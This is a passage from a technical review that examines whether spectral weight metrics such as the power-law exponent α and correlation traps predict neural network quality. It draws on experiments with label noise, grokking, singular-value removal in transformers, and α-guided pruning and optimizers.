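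Parameter count also had the stronger correlation in two groups of vision transformers, where larger models lost less accuracy. The comparison still counts the spectral metric as the winner, because the theory did not predict this direction for those groups. An examiner who only wants the more robust model would have done better with parameter count. Selecting a metric for each group from a long list also favours the spectral metrics, unless the selection and the scoring use different models.

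Wilson and colleagues compared older and newer weights for the same architectures. Among ResNets alone, the correlation between α-hat and accuracy weakened from −1.00 with the older weights to −0.20 with the newer ones. Deeper ResNets are still more accurate, so depth ranks them correctly with both sets of weights.

### Current open-weight language models

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest recent collection, with up to 499 models. It uses the Hill estimate of α on the upper half of each matrix's eigenvalues and keeps all the values instead of averaging them. A model's signature is a table with seven rows, one for each type of weight matrix, and a column for each layer. Two models are similar if their α values rise and fall with depth in the same way.

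Zhang and colleagues conclude that the signature is a meaningful proxy for broad performance trends. They predict a model's benchmark scores by averaging the scores of the models with the most similar signatures, weighting each score by roughly one over the distance between the signatures. Suppose the three closest models are at distances of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25 and score 60, 40 and 30. Their weights are about 100, 4 and 4, so the prediction is about 58.1, close to the score of the most similar model.

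The nearest neighbour will often be a close relative. Zhang and colleagues show that Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which other developers made by training Llama 3.1 further, have nearly identical spectra, with α ≈ 2.85 for both. The method can therefore predict a model's scores well by copying those of its relatives, whether or not a low α indicates quality. A stricter test would remove all relatives of a model before predicting its scores. The near-identical spectra also suggest that α would not reflect much of what later training changes, even when that training has a large effect on benchmark scores.

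Few of these studies are independent. Mahoney co-wrote the 2021 survey, the contest analysis, Yang and colleagues' study and the reanalysis by Wilson and colleagues. Yang also co-wrote the 2026 study of 499 models. The weak and negative results come largely from the same researchers, so they are harder to dismiss as critics' misuse of the tools.

### Comparing like with like

Martin and Mahoney address the reversed correlations by using α to compare models within an architecture and the spectral norm to compare models of different depths, which WeightWatcher's documentation also advises. They add that both the pooled and the within-group correlation can be correct, depending on what the analyst wants to know. Martin and colleagues likewise advise caution in comparing very different architectures, because α varies across layers differently in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models.

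A separate group's work supports the idea that narrow comparisons are easier. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) describes 120,000 convolutional networks trained on four image datasets. Predictors that used simple statistics of the weights ranked networks by accuracy with R² above 0.98, and the rankings partly carried over to datasets the predictors hadn't seen. This is strong evidence that weights contain information about accuracy, but the predictors learned from thousands of networks with known accuracies and didn't need a theory of heavy tails.

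Someone examining a large language model rarely has such a reference set. The model's published relatives are usually few and differ in size, so they don't allow a like-for-like comparison in Martin and Mahoney's sense. They are also a selected group, because developers seldom release failed training runs. A metric that ranks good models by quality may not detect a bad one, and the contest and the translation experiments both suggest that the relationship between the metric and quality can change when training goes wrong. Testing for this requires models of the same size and architecture with deliberately introduced faults.

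## Training experiments with known faults

Researchers who train their own networks can deliberately introduce a fault while keeping the architecture fixed, so they know what is wrong with each network. The networks in these experiments are small.

### Batch size and the spectral phases

Martin and Mahoney produced all five main phases by training a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and changing only the batch size. They pooled the spectra of ten networks at each size. The spectrum of the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 rows and 384 columns, changed as follows.

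| Batch size | Spectrum of the layer |
|---|---|
| 500 and 250 | Random-like |
| 100 | Bleeding-out |
| 32 | Bulk plus spikes |
| Below 32 | The spikes grow and spread, and the bulk decays |
| 2 | Heavy-tailed |

Test accuracy generally rose as the batches shrank, as Martin and Mahoney's theory predicts. However, batch size also determines how many times the weights are updated. One pass through 50,000 images takes 100 updates at batch size 500 and 25,000 at batch size 2, and the learning rate was the same for both. Training accuracy also fell at batch sizes above about 100, so the large-batch networks may have learned less. Martin and Mahoney saw much the same results when they trained for ten times as long, but even then the largest batches had far fewer updates than the smallest. They don't make a strong causal claim. The experiment shows that training settings can move a layer through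 the phases, but one can't tell from a random-like spectrum whether the batches were too large or the training too short.

### Label noise compared with ordinary settings

Loftus varied the quality of the data instead, using networks with layers of 512, 256, 128 and 10 units that learned to classify handwritten digits. Loftus replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, but kept the test labels correct, and trained three networks at each level. In a second experiment, Loftus used only correct labels and varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay in 180 combinations.

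The table gives the leave-one-out R² for predicting test accuracy. Effective rank measures how evenly the sum of the eigenvalues is spread across them, and it is 1 when they are all equal.

| Measure | 21 noise levels | 180 settings, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| α of one layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of one layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Sum of the layers' Frobenius norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
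| Largest spectral norm | Below 0 | 0.103 |

α predicted accuracy almost perfectly when label noise caused the differences. When ordinary training choices caused them, it did slightly worse than the plain weight norm. Loftus's explanation is that all the networks in the second experiment learned the same signal, so the settings affected the scale of the weights more than the shape of the spectrum.

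The contrast also depends on how widely the accuracies vary. If accuracies are spread evenly between 10% and 98%, their standard deviation is about 25 points, and an R² of 0.984 leaves a typical error of about 3 points. In the second experiment, accuracies ranged only from 91.1% to 98.6%. If evenly spread, they would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and an R² of 0.167 would leave an error of about 2 points. The same precision can therefore give a high R² in one experiment and a low R² in the other. Loftus repeated the second experiment on CIFAR-10, where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%, and again found only weak predictors, so the narrow range for digits isn't the whole explanation.

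### Why memorized noise spreads over many directions

Each training example makes a rank-one update to a layer's weights, formed from the layer's input and the backpropagated error signal. Correctly labelled images of a 3 have similar inputs and similar error signals, so their updates are nearly the same and reinforce one another. If the labels are random, one 3 may be labelled 8 and the next 1. The features that all 3s share then don't predict the label, so the network has to use features peculiar to each image.

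Suppose 100 images each contribute a pattern of strength 0.1. If the patterns coincide, they add up to one singular value of 10, but if they are perpendicular, they produce 100 singular values of 0.1, which noise could easily hide. With perpendicular patterns this weak, the network still gets the images wrong, so training continues until each pattern is strong enough by itself. Memorizing many unrelated labels therefore requires many strong patterns.

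Loftus measured this in the first layer, which has 512 eigenvalues, after the networks had fitted either correct or fully shuffled labels.

| First layer | Untrained | Correct labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues beyond the initial noise edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| α | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Largest gap from the MP law | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

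Training on the correct labels produced 33 outliers, about three per class, and training on the shuffled labels produced 389. The difference persisted when Loftus compared the networks at equal training loss, so the longer time needed to fit shuffled labels doesn't fully explain it.

Some of the 389 outliers may reflect larger weights overall. Loftus calculated the edge from the variance of the untrained weights, and for a matrix of this shape it lies at 3.27 times that variance. If 76% of the eigenvalues exceed that edge, the mean squared weight must have grown to at least 2.5 times its initial value. Doubling every weight in the untrained matrix would put about 48% of its eigenvalues above that edge. The outlier count therefore overstates the number of learned directions.

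α avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on scale. Consider two tails with the same largest eigenvalue, 16. In one, the eigenvalues above a threshold of 1 are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the Hill formula gives α = 1.6. In the other, the eigenvalues above a threshold of 8 are 10, 11, 13 and 16, and α = 3.3. The second tail has many large eigenvalues of similar size, as memorization would produce, and its α is higher even though nothing in it is weaker.

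But a high α alone doesn't identify memorization. The network with shuffled labels had an α between those of the untrained network and the good one, so a half-trained network could have the same value. The outlier share and the distance from the MP law help separate the two cases, because the spectrum of a network that has learned little stays close to that law.

Effective rank distinguishes correct from shuffled labels less consistently than α does. In the first layer of the digit network, shuffled labels reduced effective rank more than correct labels did. In the large fully connected layer of a convolutional network, correct labels reduced it from 0.985 to 0.691, and shuffled labels only to 0.933. In that layer, α was again lower for correct labels (2.1) than for shuffled ones (6.1).

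Loftus also tested the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues, a standard measure in quantum physics, by dividing the smaller of each pair of adjacent gaps by the larger and averaging the results. Unrelated numbers give an average of about 0.39. Eigenvalues of large random symmetric matrices give about 0.53 because they repel one another. Loftus expected training to change this average, but it was already 0.53 in the random initial weights and stayed there during training with both correct and shuffled labels. This measure therefore can't be used to distinguish learning from memorization, even where the overall shape of the spectrum changes greatly.

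### Choosing the layer and testing real mistakes

The result of 0.984 comes from the layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs. Loftus proposes measuring at the bottleneck, the layer that compresses its input most, provided it has at least about 50 eigenvalues. That rule identifies the best layer in the convolutional network, which compresses 8,192 numbers to 256, but it doesn't identify a unique layer in the digit network, where two layers halve their input. In a ResNet-18, the best predictor was the effective rank of a middle layer that has the same compression ratio as many others. An examiner with a new architecture would therefore need noisy and clean reference networks to choose a layer and metric.

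Random labels are also an artificial fault. For a more realistic test, Loftus used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabelled, with their mistakes left in. Loftus calibrated a noise detector on networks trained with random label errors, then applied it to networks trained on the human labels. It correctly estimated 0% noise for the clean labels. Its estimate was off by 3 points for labels with about 9% mistakes, and 9 points too low for labels with about 40% mistakes. People confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, so their mistakes have some structure that many images share. A network can probably learn such mistakes with fewer separate patterns than it needs for random errors.

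This is good evidence that α can estimate label noise, but the detector still depends on data, because calibrating it requires training networks of the same architecture on a similar dataset with known amounts of noise. A developer who suspects a new batch of labels could do that, but an outside examiner who has only the finished model usually couldn't, and would have no way to know whether a high α came from bad labels or from a different learning rate.

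### A network that generalizes and then gets worse

Overfitting can also develop with correct labels. Prakash and Martin studied it during grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. Their network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned from 1,000 images of digits. They multiplied its initial weights by 8, which encourages grokking, and used no weight decay. They then trained it for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the images.

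| | About 100,000 steps | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Near perfect | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Test accuracy | Low | Highest | About 50% |
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Prakash and Martin call the late decline anti-grokking. Training accuracy can't distinguish it from the early phase, but α is high before the network generalizes and very low after the decline. They also compared α with the weight norm and three measures that other researchers had proposed for tracking grokking, none of which clearly identified the late decline.

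The results give less support to the claim that α = 2 is ideal. Test accuracy peaked when the average α was 2.9 and was already falling by the time α reached 2. The first layer's final value of 0.9 is odd, because the ordinary maximum-likelihood formula always gives more than 1. A fit that sets an upper limit on the tail as well as a lower one can give a smaller value, so the 0.9 isn't directly comparable with an ordinary α.

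A low α accompanied severe overfitting in one small network, but this result doesn't establish how often a low α means overfitting in other networks, especially since few developers train for 2 million passes on 1,000 images. With a weight decay of 0.01, the same network lost only a little accuracy and then stayed near its peak, while α levelled off around 2.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which grokking, or delayed generalization, occurs without weight decay. Too much weight decay, however, can prevent generalization. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a small network generalized in all five runs at each of three moderate weight decay settings. At stronger settings, its weights shrank almost to zero, the first layer's effective rank fell to 1, and test accuracy stayed at chance. Too much regularization, as well as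 too little, can therefore produce a spectrum with one dominant direction.

### Correlation traps

Prakash and Martin's other signal is the correlation trap, an outlier that survives shuffling the weights. One very large weight is enough to create a trap. In the first layer of the digit network, with the usual initialization multiplied by 8, weights start between −0.29 and 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.165. By the detection formula for rank-one patterns, a single weight larger than about 3.3 in magnitude would create an outlier if the other weights kept that spread. After the decline, the layer contained weights of −14.78 and 5.67, which would both create traps wherever shuffling put them.

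In the 2025 results, the network without weight decay averaged 7.5 traps in the first layer and one in the second after the decline. With weight decay, it had two in the first and one in the second. The text reports no traps before the decline, but the table lists one in each layer at peak accuracy for the network without weight decay. The later versions list zero at peak accuracy, although a separate check in the latest version found about two across the three layers at that point and 34 after the decline. Treating any trap as a sign of overfitting would therefore give false alarms, but a large increase in the count is still a clear signal.

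*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) added a small transformer that learns modular addition, the remainder when x + y is divided by 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% at the peak and 68% afterwards, while the average number of traps per weight matrix rose from zero to 4.9. This version treats traps as the main signal and α as a secondary one, because α fell below 2 only after test accuracy had dropped. The paper's abstract says accuracy collapses to chance, but 50% on ten digits and 68% on 113 possible remainders are far above chance.

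The latest version, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, May 2026), repeats the digit experiment in ten independent runs and no longer uses α as a signal. It also adds an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that learns to combine facts from an artificial database. Trained with a small weight decay, this model also lost much of its test accuracy, and traps appeared around the time the loss on new data began to rise. These repetitions make the pattern more credible, but all three versions come from the same two researchers, one of whom develops WeightWatcher.

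Prakash and Martin also tested whether traps do harm. They shuffled a matrix, deleted the outlying component and put the remaining entries back in their original places. They trained a digit network with 50.33% test accuracy for another 3,000 passes under three conditions.

| Treatment | Final test accuracy | Traps left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.75% | 37.8 |
| Reducing the largest weights by a matched amount | 58.92% | 10.6 |
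| Removing the traps | 64.46% | 2.2 |

Removing traps helped most, so at least some of them were harmful. But reducing the largest weights achieved about 60% of that gain without any spectral analysis. Neither treatment brought the network close to the 88.8% that a similar one averaged before its decline.

An individual trap can be harmful, useful or irrelevant. To find the influential ones without test data, Prakash and Martin feed the network random inputs and measure how much its outputs change when they remove each trap. In the three tasks, this score had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 with the change in test error. A high score means that a trap affects the outputs, but labelled data is still needed to check whether removing it helps or hurts.

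They use a regression model to illustrate why an outlier can be harmful or helpful. The model has c times as many input features as training examples, and its data have one dominant direction of strength γ. This direction produces a visible outlier if γ exceeds √c. If the correct answers depend on the direction, it raises the error on new data when γ is below c(c − 2) and lowers it when γ is above. For c = 4, outliers of strength 4 and 16 are both visible, but the first is harmful and the second helpful. The model doesn't explain traps, because its outlier comes from the data, whereas a trap comes from shuffled weights.

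Prakash and Martin found many traps and an unusually large number of layers with α below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They haven't tested whether these traps affect either model's performance on new data, so the counts are a reason to test particular layers but don't establish that the models are overfitted.

### Why α has no single direction of alarm

Loftus found lighter tails in networks that had memorized noise, while Prakash and Martin found a very heavy tail in a network that had overfitted. The table compares their values of α for good and faulty networks.

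| Experiment and fault | α, good network | α, faulty network |
|---|---|---|
| Loftus, digits, shuffled labels | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Loftus, photographs, shuffled labels | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Prakash and Martin, digits, before generalizing | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Prakash and Martin, digits, after the decline | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Prakash and Martin, modular addition, before generalizing | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Prakash and Martin, modular addition, after the decline | 2.0 | 3.9 |

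The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Prakash and Martin's networks fitted the training data before they generalized, and at that stage their tails were lighter than at the peak, as in Loftus's memorizing networks. The only exception is the digit network after its decline, when its tails were heavier than at the peak.

Large weights could explain that exception. A few huge weights produce a few widely separated eigenvalues, which lower α, while thousands of unrelated labels produce many eigenvalues of similar size, which raise it. If so, the studies found opposite effects on α because they examined different faults. But traps also appeared in the modular-addition network, and its α rose. Prakash and Martin respond that its layers were strongly overfitted throughout training and that power-law fits are unreliable after the decline. That may be true, but they offered this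 explanation after seeing the result, and an examiner with a single set of weights couldn't tell which case applied.

Measuring the absolute distance from 2 doesn't solve the problem, because the digit network's average α was 2.9 at its best and 1.1 at its worst, both 0.9 away from 2.

The two studies also seem to put α on different scales. For an untrained layer with the dimensions of Loftus's first layer, the MP law gives a Hill estimate of about 6.5 without the added 1 and about 7.5 with it. Loftus reports 6.5, which suggests that those values need 1 added before they are compared with WeightWatcher's. The correction doesn't change the direction of Loftus's results, but it matters for any fixed threshold. Loftus reports that α for a typical trained network ranges from 1.47 to 1.87, depending on where the tail starts. Uncorrected, those values fall in WeightWatcher's warning range below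 2. Adding 1 gives 2.47 to 2.87, which is in its healthy range.

The length of training could also explain part of the disagreement. Loftus trained the digit networks for 30 passes with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Prakash and Martin trained theirs for 2 million passes with AdamW, which scales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so weights can keep changing when the gradients are tiny. Training with each optimizer for millions of steps, on both shuffled and correct labels, would separate the effects of the data, the optimizer and the duration, but neither study includes those runs.

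## Experiments that alter trained weights or layer settings

Prakash and Martin deleted correlation traps from a network's weights and then measured the network's accuracy. Other researchers have deleted whole regions of the spectrum in the same way to find out which singular values a network relies on. Related methods use α to set how each layer is trained or pruned, which tests whether α is useful.

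### Removing singular components

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, one for each singular value:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}.$$

To remove a component, researchers set its singular value to zero and add up the remaining components. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (−1, −3) has singular values 4 and 2. Setting the smaller value to zero changes the rows to (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The new matrix still maps (1, 1) to (4, −4), but it maps (1, −1) to (0, 0) instead of (2, 2).

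The damage from removing a singular component depends on the inputs as well as on the singular value, because component i adds σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ to the output for an input x. Suppose typical inputs have length 50 along a direction with singular value 0.2, and length 1 along a direction with singular value 4. Removing the first component changes the output by 10, while removing the second changes it by 4.

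### Image networks with a random-looking bulk

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested whether the bulk of a trained matrix still behaves like noise. They used small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and released versions of AlexNet and VGG. In every layer they tested, the spacings between neighbouring singular values agreed with random matrix theory. Most singular vectors also looked random, meaning that their entries resembled draws from a Gaussian. For a matrix with 512 columns, that Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. In the fully connected layers, only the vectors for the largest singular values clearly departed from this pattern. Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of the spectrum stays random and a few large components encode what the network learned.

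The spacings are weak evidence for this conclusion, since they also looked random in Loftus's networks that had memorized shuffled labels. The singular vectors are better evidence, but they too can look random in a network that has learned. In an example from Thamm and colleagues, a "teacher" network with random weights labels the training data. A student network that copies the teacher perfectly has learned all it can, yet its weights pass every test of randomness.

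Thamm and colleagues also found a less artificial case, called lazy learning. If a network's outputs are multiplied by a large constant before they become probabilities, tiny weight changes have large effects, so the weights barely move during training. A lazy network reached 50.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary one. The spectrum and singular vectors of the lazy network's second hidden layer still looked random after training, but restoring that layer's initial weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%. What the layer learned had therefore added about eight points of accuracy without visibly changing its spectrum. The difference between the final and initial weights did show a low-rank pattern, but an outside examiner seldom has the initial weights.

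In *Small Singular Values Matter*, the same group (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) later removed the smallest 20% of the singular values from three layers of similar networks. The accuracy of an ordinary network hardly changed, but a lazy network lost much of its accuracy.

A network whose first two layers kept their random initial weights throughout training reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all the layers could learn. Removing singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers lowered the fully trained network's accuracy only to 50%, but reduced the network with the frozen layers to random guessing.

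The frozen layers had learned nothing, so the collapse can't have come from removing learned information. The later layers had adapted to the frozen layers' particular random weights and stopped working when those weights changed. Removal therefore tests whether the rest of the network depends on a component. To find out whether training created the component, researchers have to compare the trained weights with the initial ones.

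### Large and small singular values in transformers

Staats and colleagues also examined the transformers BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters), and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, the query matrices departed further from the MP law than did the attention-output matrices, which combine the results of attention. To test whether these departures matter, they sorted each Pythia matrix's singular values into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type.

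Removing the largest tenth of the spectrum raised perplexity sharply for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily from the largest group to the smallest. In the two feed-forward matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing groups from the middle.

Matrix shape helps explain this. In a square random matrix, many singular values start near zero, so training can't shrink them much further. A 4096-by-1024 matrix with σ = 0.02, however, starts with all its singular values above about 0.64. If training pushes one down to 0.2, the layer now suppresses a direction, and the spectrum has an outlier below its lower edge, which most studies would miss because they examine only the upper edge.

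Staats and colleagues tested whether these small outliers relate to the data by comparing singular vectors with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. A random vector in 768 dimensions would have a best overlap of only about 0.12. During Pythia's training, the singular vectors with the largest singular values aligned with the data within the first 1,000 updates, but those with the smallest did so only late in training.

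Fine-tuning seemed to make the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on yes-or-no questions was normal when they removed the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning it for the task, but fell sharply when they removed them afterwards. They concluded that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values, and warned that compressing an aligned model could erase its alignment.

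The order of the two steps complicates that conclusion, because fine-tuning can repair the damage only in the model that lost components beforehand. The small values could therefore seem more important after fine-tuning even if fine-tuning stored nothing in them. Giving both models the same further training after the removal would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also didn't test the warning about alignment, because it measured only question answering.

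Compression research supports the narrower claim that size is a poor guide to importance. Asante, Chang and Li (2026), in *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models*, estimate how much the loss would rise if they removed component i:

$$I_i=-\sigma_i g_i+\tfrac12\sigma_i^2h_i,$$

where gᵢ and hᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to σᵢ. If both gradients are zero, a component with σ = 2 and h = 0.01 has an importance of 0.02, while one with σ = 0.2 and h = 5 has an importance of 0.1. The smaller component matters five times as much.

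This score was used to compress Llama 2 7B for grade-school mathematics problems. At 16-fold compression, the model solved about 27% of the problems, compared with about 9% for the best of four competing methods, one of which ranks components by relearned singular values. Below about fivefold compression, all the methods did equally well. The score uses derivatives that require task data, so it can't be computed from the weights alone.

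### Outliers in transformer attention

Dewage and colleagues removed outliers from much larger models. The table gives the accuracy before and after each removal. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the right ending for a passage. MMLU tests knowledge across academic subjects, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. Random guessing would get about 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and 50% on PIQA.

| Removed from the attention matrices | Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
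|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outliers | Mistral 7B | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| Random bulk values, as many as there are outliers | Llama 2 7B | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| Random bulk values, 75% as many | LLaMA 7B | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| Random bulk values, value matrices only | Llama 3 8B | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

Mistral lost almost all its measured ability without its outliers, and Dewage and colleagues conclude that the outliers hold a dominant part of what the model learned. However, this result isn't directly comparable with the result of removing bulk components, because the two removals were tested on different models. The experiments also matched the number of components removed but not their size. Outliers are by definition the largest components, so removing them changes a matrix far more than removing the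 same number from the bulk.

The cutoff also classifies about a third of the singular values in Mistral's attention matrices, 112,458 in total, as outliers. In a square matrix of pure noise, it would flag 31% of the singular values, and these would account for 72% of the sum of squared singular values. The corresponding share for Llama 2's value matrices is not much higher, at 79%. The experiment therefore shows that Mistral depends on the largest third of its attention components, but not that the MP law identified the part that was learned.

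The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that the bulk of a spectrum can contribute to a model's performance. Removing 7,013 bulk components, about a fifth of the singular values in Llama 3's value matrices, reduced its MMLU score to chance. Each result in the table comes from a single random selection of components, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but a 40-point fall is unlikely to be a fluke.

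These removals don't show what a component does. If a layer contains two perpendicular features of equal strength, the decomposition can return any pair of perpendicular mixtures of them. Removing one mixture damages both features, even though it matches neither. A component may also have a function even if the network still works without it, because another component may do the same job.

### Domain training that leaves the spectrum unchanged

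In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) studied how the spectrum changes when a general language model continues training on a specialized subject. They further trained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on mathematics, instructions, code or general text, usually for 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The singular values barely changed. To check whether the small changes mattered, Borodin and colleagues put the old singular values back into the new matrices and kept the new singular vectors, and the quality of the models stayed the same. The models had adapted by rotating their singular vectors, which the eigenvalue histogram doesn't measure.

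α would therefore barely register this training, as the near-identical spectra of Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3 also suggested. The same stability may help examiners trace where a model came from. It doesn't contradict the finding that small singular values matter, since a model may need a component even if further training leaves its singular value alone.

The weight difference ΔW was more informative. Borodin and colleagues removed its smallest singular values and added the remainder back to the original weights. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its mathematics score when half of the singular values were removed, and the 13-billion-parameter model kept its score when 70% were removed. The 1-billion-parameter model lost about 10% of its score when only 30% were removed.

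Borodin and colleagues also tested whether α identifies the parts of a model that matter. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. The team restored a few heads at a time to their earlier weights, in an order set by α or another metric, and measured how quickly the model lost its new mathematical ability. Ordering by α did about as well as a random order.

A simple comparison of norms did much better. Each head's score was the distance it had moved during mathematics training minus the distance it had moved during training on general text, with both distances scaled from 0 to 1. In the 7-billion-parameter model, restoring the 15% of heads with the lowest scores improved mathematics accuracy by up to 4%, and restoring up to 60% caused no significant loss. This method requires the base model and a second version trained on general text. α requires only the weights, but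 it failed here at the task for which a data-free metric would be most useful.

### Letting α control each layer

Three methods treat α as a measure of how much each layer has learned. TempBalance (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives layers with a high α a higher learning rate so that they catch up. AlphaPruning (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes more weights from those layers because they seem to have learned less. AlphaDecay (He, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies stronger weight decay to layers with a high α and weaker decay to layers with a low α.

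All three convert α into a multiplier by the same kind of formula:

$$m_i=s_1+(s_2-s_1)\,\frac{\alpha_i-\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}.$$

The user chooses two multipliers, s₁ for the layer with the lowest α and s₂ for the layer with the highest. The table shows the result for three layers of equal size with s₁ = 0.8 and s₂ = 1.2. It uses a base learning rate of 0.1, a base weight decay of 0.05, and a target of deleting 70% of the weights overall. For pruning, the multipliers need rescaling so that the shares of weights deleted from each layer average 70%.

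| Layer | α | Multiplier | Learning rate (TempBalance) | Weight decay (AlphaDecay) | Share deleted (AlphaPruning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 57% |
| B | 3 | 0.93 | 0.093 | 0.047 | 67% |
| C | 5 | 1.20 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 86% |

The multipliers depend only on the relative positions of the α values. Layers with α values of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.03 would get the same multipliers as the layers in the table, even though these differences are far smaller than the error in a typical fit. Adding a fourth layer with α = 12 would narrow the range of the first three multipliers to 0.80–0.92. Success with this formula therefore can't show that any particular value of α, such as 2, is ideal.

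The gains over uniform settings vary widely. TempBalance improved the accuracy of several image classifiers over ordinary training. *HTMuon* (Pang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a perplexity for AlphaDecay that is 0.11 lower than Adam's on a LLaMA model with one billion parameters. AlphaPruning had the largest effect. When SparseGPT deletes 70% of LLaMA 7B's weights, perplexity is about 26 if every layer loses the same share and about 19 with AlphaPruning.

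### Do the gains show that α measures layer quality?

A rule based on α could work because α reflects what a layer has learned, or because it tracks something simpler, such as the layer's depth, type, shape or norm. Controls that use those properties instead of α can help distinguish these explanations.

Weight norms are the weakest explanation for the results. TempBalance outperformed a carefully tuned penalty on spectral norms, and in the AlphaPruning experiments, shape metrics were generally better than norms for deciding how much to prune from each layer. This is reasonable evidence that α provides information beyond the size of the weights.

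Layer depth is a stronger alternative to α for deciding how much of each layer to delete. In *Determining Layer-Wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective*, Huang and colleagues (2025) increase the deleted share by a fixed amount from each layer to the next, without using spectra. With a different pruning method, their rule reduced the perplexity of Llama 2 7B at 70% deletion by about 52 points compared with uniform deletion. This shows that a large gain over uniform deletion is possible without α, but because the setups differ, the figures don't show which rule is better.

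Layer type could also account for part of the gains. Query matrices departed further from the MP law than attention-output matrices in all three transformers that Staats and colleagues examined, so a rule based on α will tend to treat the two types differently. Unless the analyst corrects for it, α also depends on a matrix's proportions, which differ between types. One could test this directly by running AlphaDecay once, averaging its multipliers for each type of matrix, and training a second model with those averages fixed. If the second model performed as well, measuring α during training would add no benefit.

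Successfully allocating sparsity or learning rates across layers is weaker evidence about layer quality than it may seem. AlphaPruning tests whether a layer can lose many weights without much harm to the model. A layer may tolerate this because it learned little, or because other layers duplicate the useful things it learned. TempBalance tests whether a layer benefits from larger steps, which depends on the optimizer and the stage of training as well as on what the layer has learned.

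The gains also do not confirm that the tails follow a power law. Thamm and colleagues fitted power laws to eight weight matrices from trained image networks and could reject the fit for six. Borodin and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers in OLMo 2 fitted a power law less well as the models trained on more data and improved. After 100 billion tokens, many attention heads had spectra with several narrow peaks, which a single exponent describes poorly.

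### Making the tails heavier

If heavy tails cause good performance, producing them deliberately should help. HTMuon tests this by changing Muon, an optimizer for large language models. Muon sets all singular values of the momentum matrix, a running average of recent gradients, to 1, so every direction gets an equally large update. HTMuon instead raises each singular value to the power 0.125, so values of 100, 1 and 0.01 become 1.78, 1 and 0.56.

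If the k-th largest singular value of the momentum is proportional to k^(−s), its eigenvalues have α = 1 + 1/(2s). HTMuon raises the singular values to the power p, which changes this to α = 1 + 1/(2sp). With s = 1, the momentum has α = 1.5 and HTMuon's update has α = 5. HTMuon's updates therefore have much lighter tails than the momentum, but heavier tails than Muon's updates, which have no tail.

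Pang and colleagues trained LLaMA models of four sizes with both optimizers. For the largest model, they used HTMuon only on every fifth step to save time.

| Parameters | Perplexity with Muon | Perplexity with HTMuon |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion | 14.33 | 14.17 |

HTMuon also produced weights with a lower α in most layers. The improvement is clear in the two small models but nearly disappears at 350 million parameters. HTMuon is also slower than Muon, taking 2.46 hours rather than 0.67 in a rerun of the smallest model. A faster approximation took 0.71 hours and kept about a third of the improvement.

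Pang and colleagues replaced the momentum's singular values with a fixed heavy-tailed sequence, k^(−0.25). Compared with Muon, this reduced perplexity by 0.28 and 0.58 in the two smallest models. Since the sequence was the same at every step and in every layer, the gain can't come from information in the original singular values.

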